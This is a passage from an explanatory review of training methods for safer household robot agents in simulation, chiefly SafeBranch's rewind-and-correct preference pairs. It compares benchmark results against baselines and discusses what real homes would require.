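3. The simulator restores the scene to the moment before that step, and the original model chooses again with the correction in its prompt. This time it turns the fan off.
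4. The researchers delete the correction and keep the two choices as a pair, with the same images, instruction and history.

A language-model judge and the researchers themselves removed bad pairs, leaving 475 for training. The model first learned to imitate the safe choices, then trained on the pairs by minimising

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid h)}{\pi_0(y^+\mid h)}-\log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid h)}{\pi_0(y^-\mid h)}\right]\right)$$

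Here $h$ is the shared situation, $y^+$ the safe choice, $y^-$ the unsafe one and $\pi_0$ the model after imitation. The function $\sigma$ maps the bracketed expression to a number between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss responds to it. The loss falls as the safe choice becomes more likely relative to the unsafe one. This is preference learning, which needs no reward function or cost budget. Since the two choices share everything up to that step, the training signal doesn't include unrelated differences between two long runs.

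When Lee and colleagues left the correction in the training prompts instead of deleting it, safe success fell from 28.1% to 13.8%, because the model had learned to rely on one and no longer received it.

They tested the model on 32 IS-Bench tasks held out from training and on two sets of altered tasks. One set adds an object to each scene, and the other replaces the target object with an unfamiliar kind.

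| Method | Task success, IS-Bench | Safe success, IS-Bench | Safe success, extra object | Safe success, new target |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original model | 65.6% | 3.1% | 5.1% | 4.8% |
| Model checks its own actions | 60.7% | 7.1% | 5.3% | 8.2% |
| Model compares two actions one step ahead | 21.9% | 0.0% | 6.1% | 4.4% |
| Preferences between whole runs | 65.6% | 0.0% | 11.8% | 7.5% |
| Imitating the safe choices only | 59.4% | 21.9% | 34.7% | 43.4% |
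| SafeBranch | 59.4% | 28.1% | 35.5% | 46.9% |
| Original model with GPT-4o as critic | 65.6% | 40.6% | 52.4% | 61.6% |

The headline claim of roughly ten times more safe successes refers to the last column, where the rate rose from 4.8% to 46.9%. The starting rate was very low, and more than half of the episodes still failed or were unsafe. Lee and colleagues don't state whether the altered tasks exclude versions of the tasks they trained on. On the 32 held-out tasks, safe successes rose from one to nine, while ordinary successes fell from 21 to 19.

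Finding the decisive step clearly helped, since preferences between whole runs brought little or no improvement. But imitating the corrected choices already gave seven safe successes out of 32, and training on the pairs added only two. The researchers ran the training once and used the same 32 tasks to choose which version of the model to report. Safe success was 28.1% after 30 updates but 16.1% after 50, so the small lead over imitation is very uncertain. The pairs had a clearer effect on the share of safety conditions met. With a new target object, training on the pairs met 79.5% of them, compared with 68.9% for imitation.

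A critic that makes a GPT-4o call to check each step was safer than SafeBranch in all three tests, but SafeBranch needs GPT-4o only to build its training data, which took 1,875 calls.

On SafetyALFRED, Lee and colleagues had only recorded scenes to work with, so they couldn't rewind. They told the model what type of hazard was present, kept its answer if it matched the prescribed action, and removed the hint before training. The share of hazards it handled correctly rose from 27.4% to 43.8%, compared with 32.3% for a model that checked its own actions. The rate rose from 3.4% to 42.8% for property damage but stayed at 7.9% for food spoilage, where this procedure produced no training pairs.

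The decisive step sometimes comes before the danger becomes visible. In 390 of 743 candidate pairs, an action was unsafe because of an earlier action or state. When the task was rewound and run again, the new run avoided the same hazard in 255 of those cases. GPT-4o had at most 30 steps to search, and finding one bad movement among 1,800 would probably be much harder.

### What a real home offers these methods

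ITES needs subgoals that a designer can define and a network can classify as safe or unsafe. Navigation in a real home nearly meets this requirement, because a robot can build a map and use positions on it as subgoals. Handling objects is harder. For example, "the mug upright in the sink" is a useful subgoal, but the robot would have to recognise it from images, and whether the subgoal is safe may depend on what else is in the sink.

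Progressive Safeguards needs a known task structure, which routine household jobs have. Anyone who cooks can write down that the hob must be off at the end and that a knife needs washing after cutting raw chicken. Current vision-language models could probably detect many of these events, though with errors, but in an open world such a list is never complete.

SafeBranch also requires known safety conditions and a way to return the environment exactly to an earlier moment, which only a simulator can do. Outside a simulator, a person can put a mug back on the shelf, which may be close enough for some mistakes, but nobody can restore a broken glass or undo a burn. A world model could in principle replay a decision from a recorded image, but its predictions might be wrong.

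For physical robots, Lee and colleagues suggest that a human operator or a safety monitor could stop a dangerous action before it happens and supply a safe one for the same situation. That would produce a training pair without rewinding, but the operator or monitor would have to recognise the danger in time. They have not tested this on a real robot, and they recommend either simulation or this kind of interruption when harm can't be undone.
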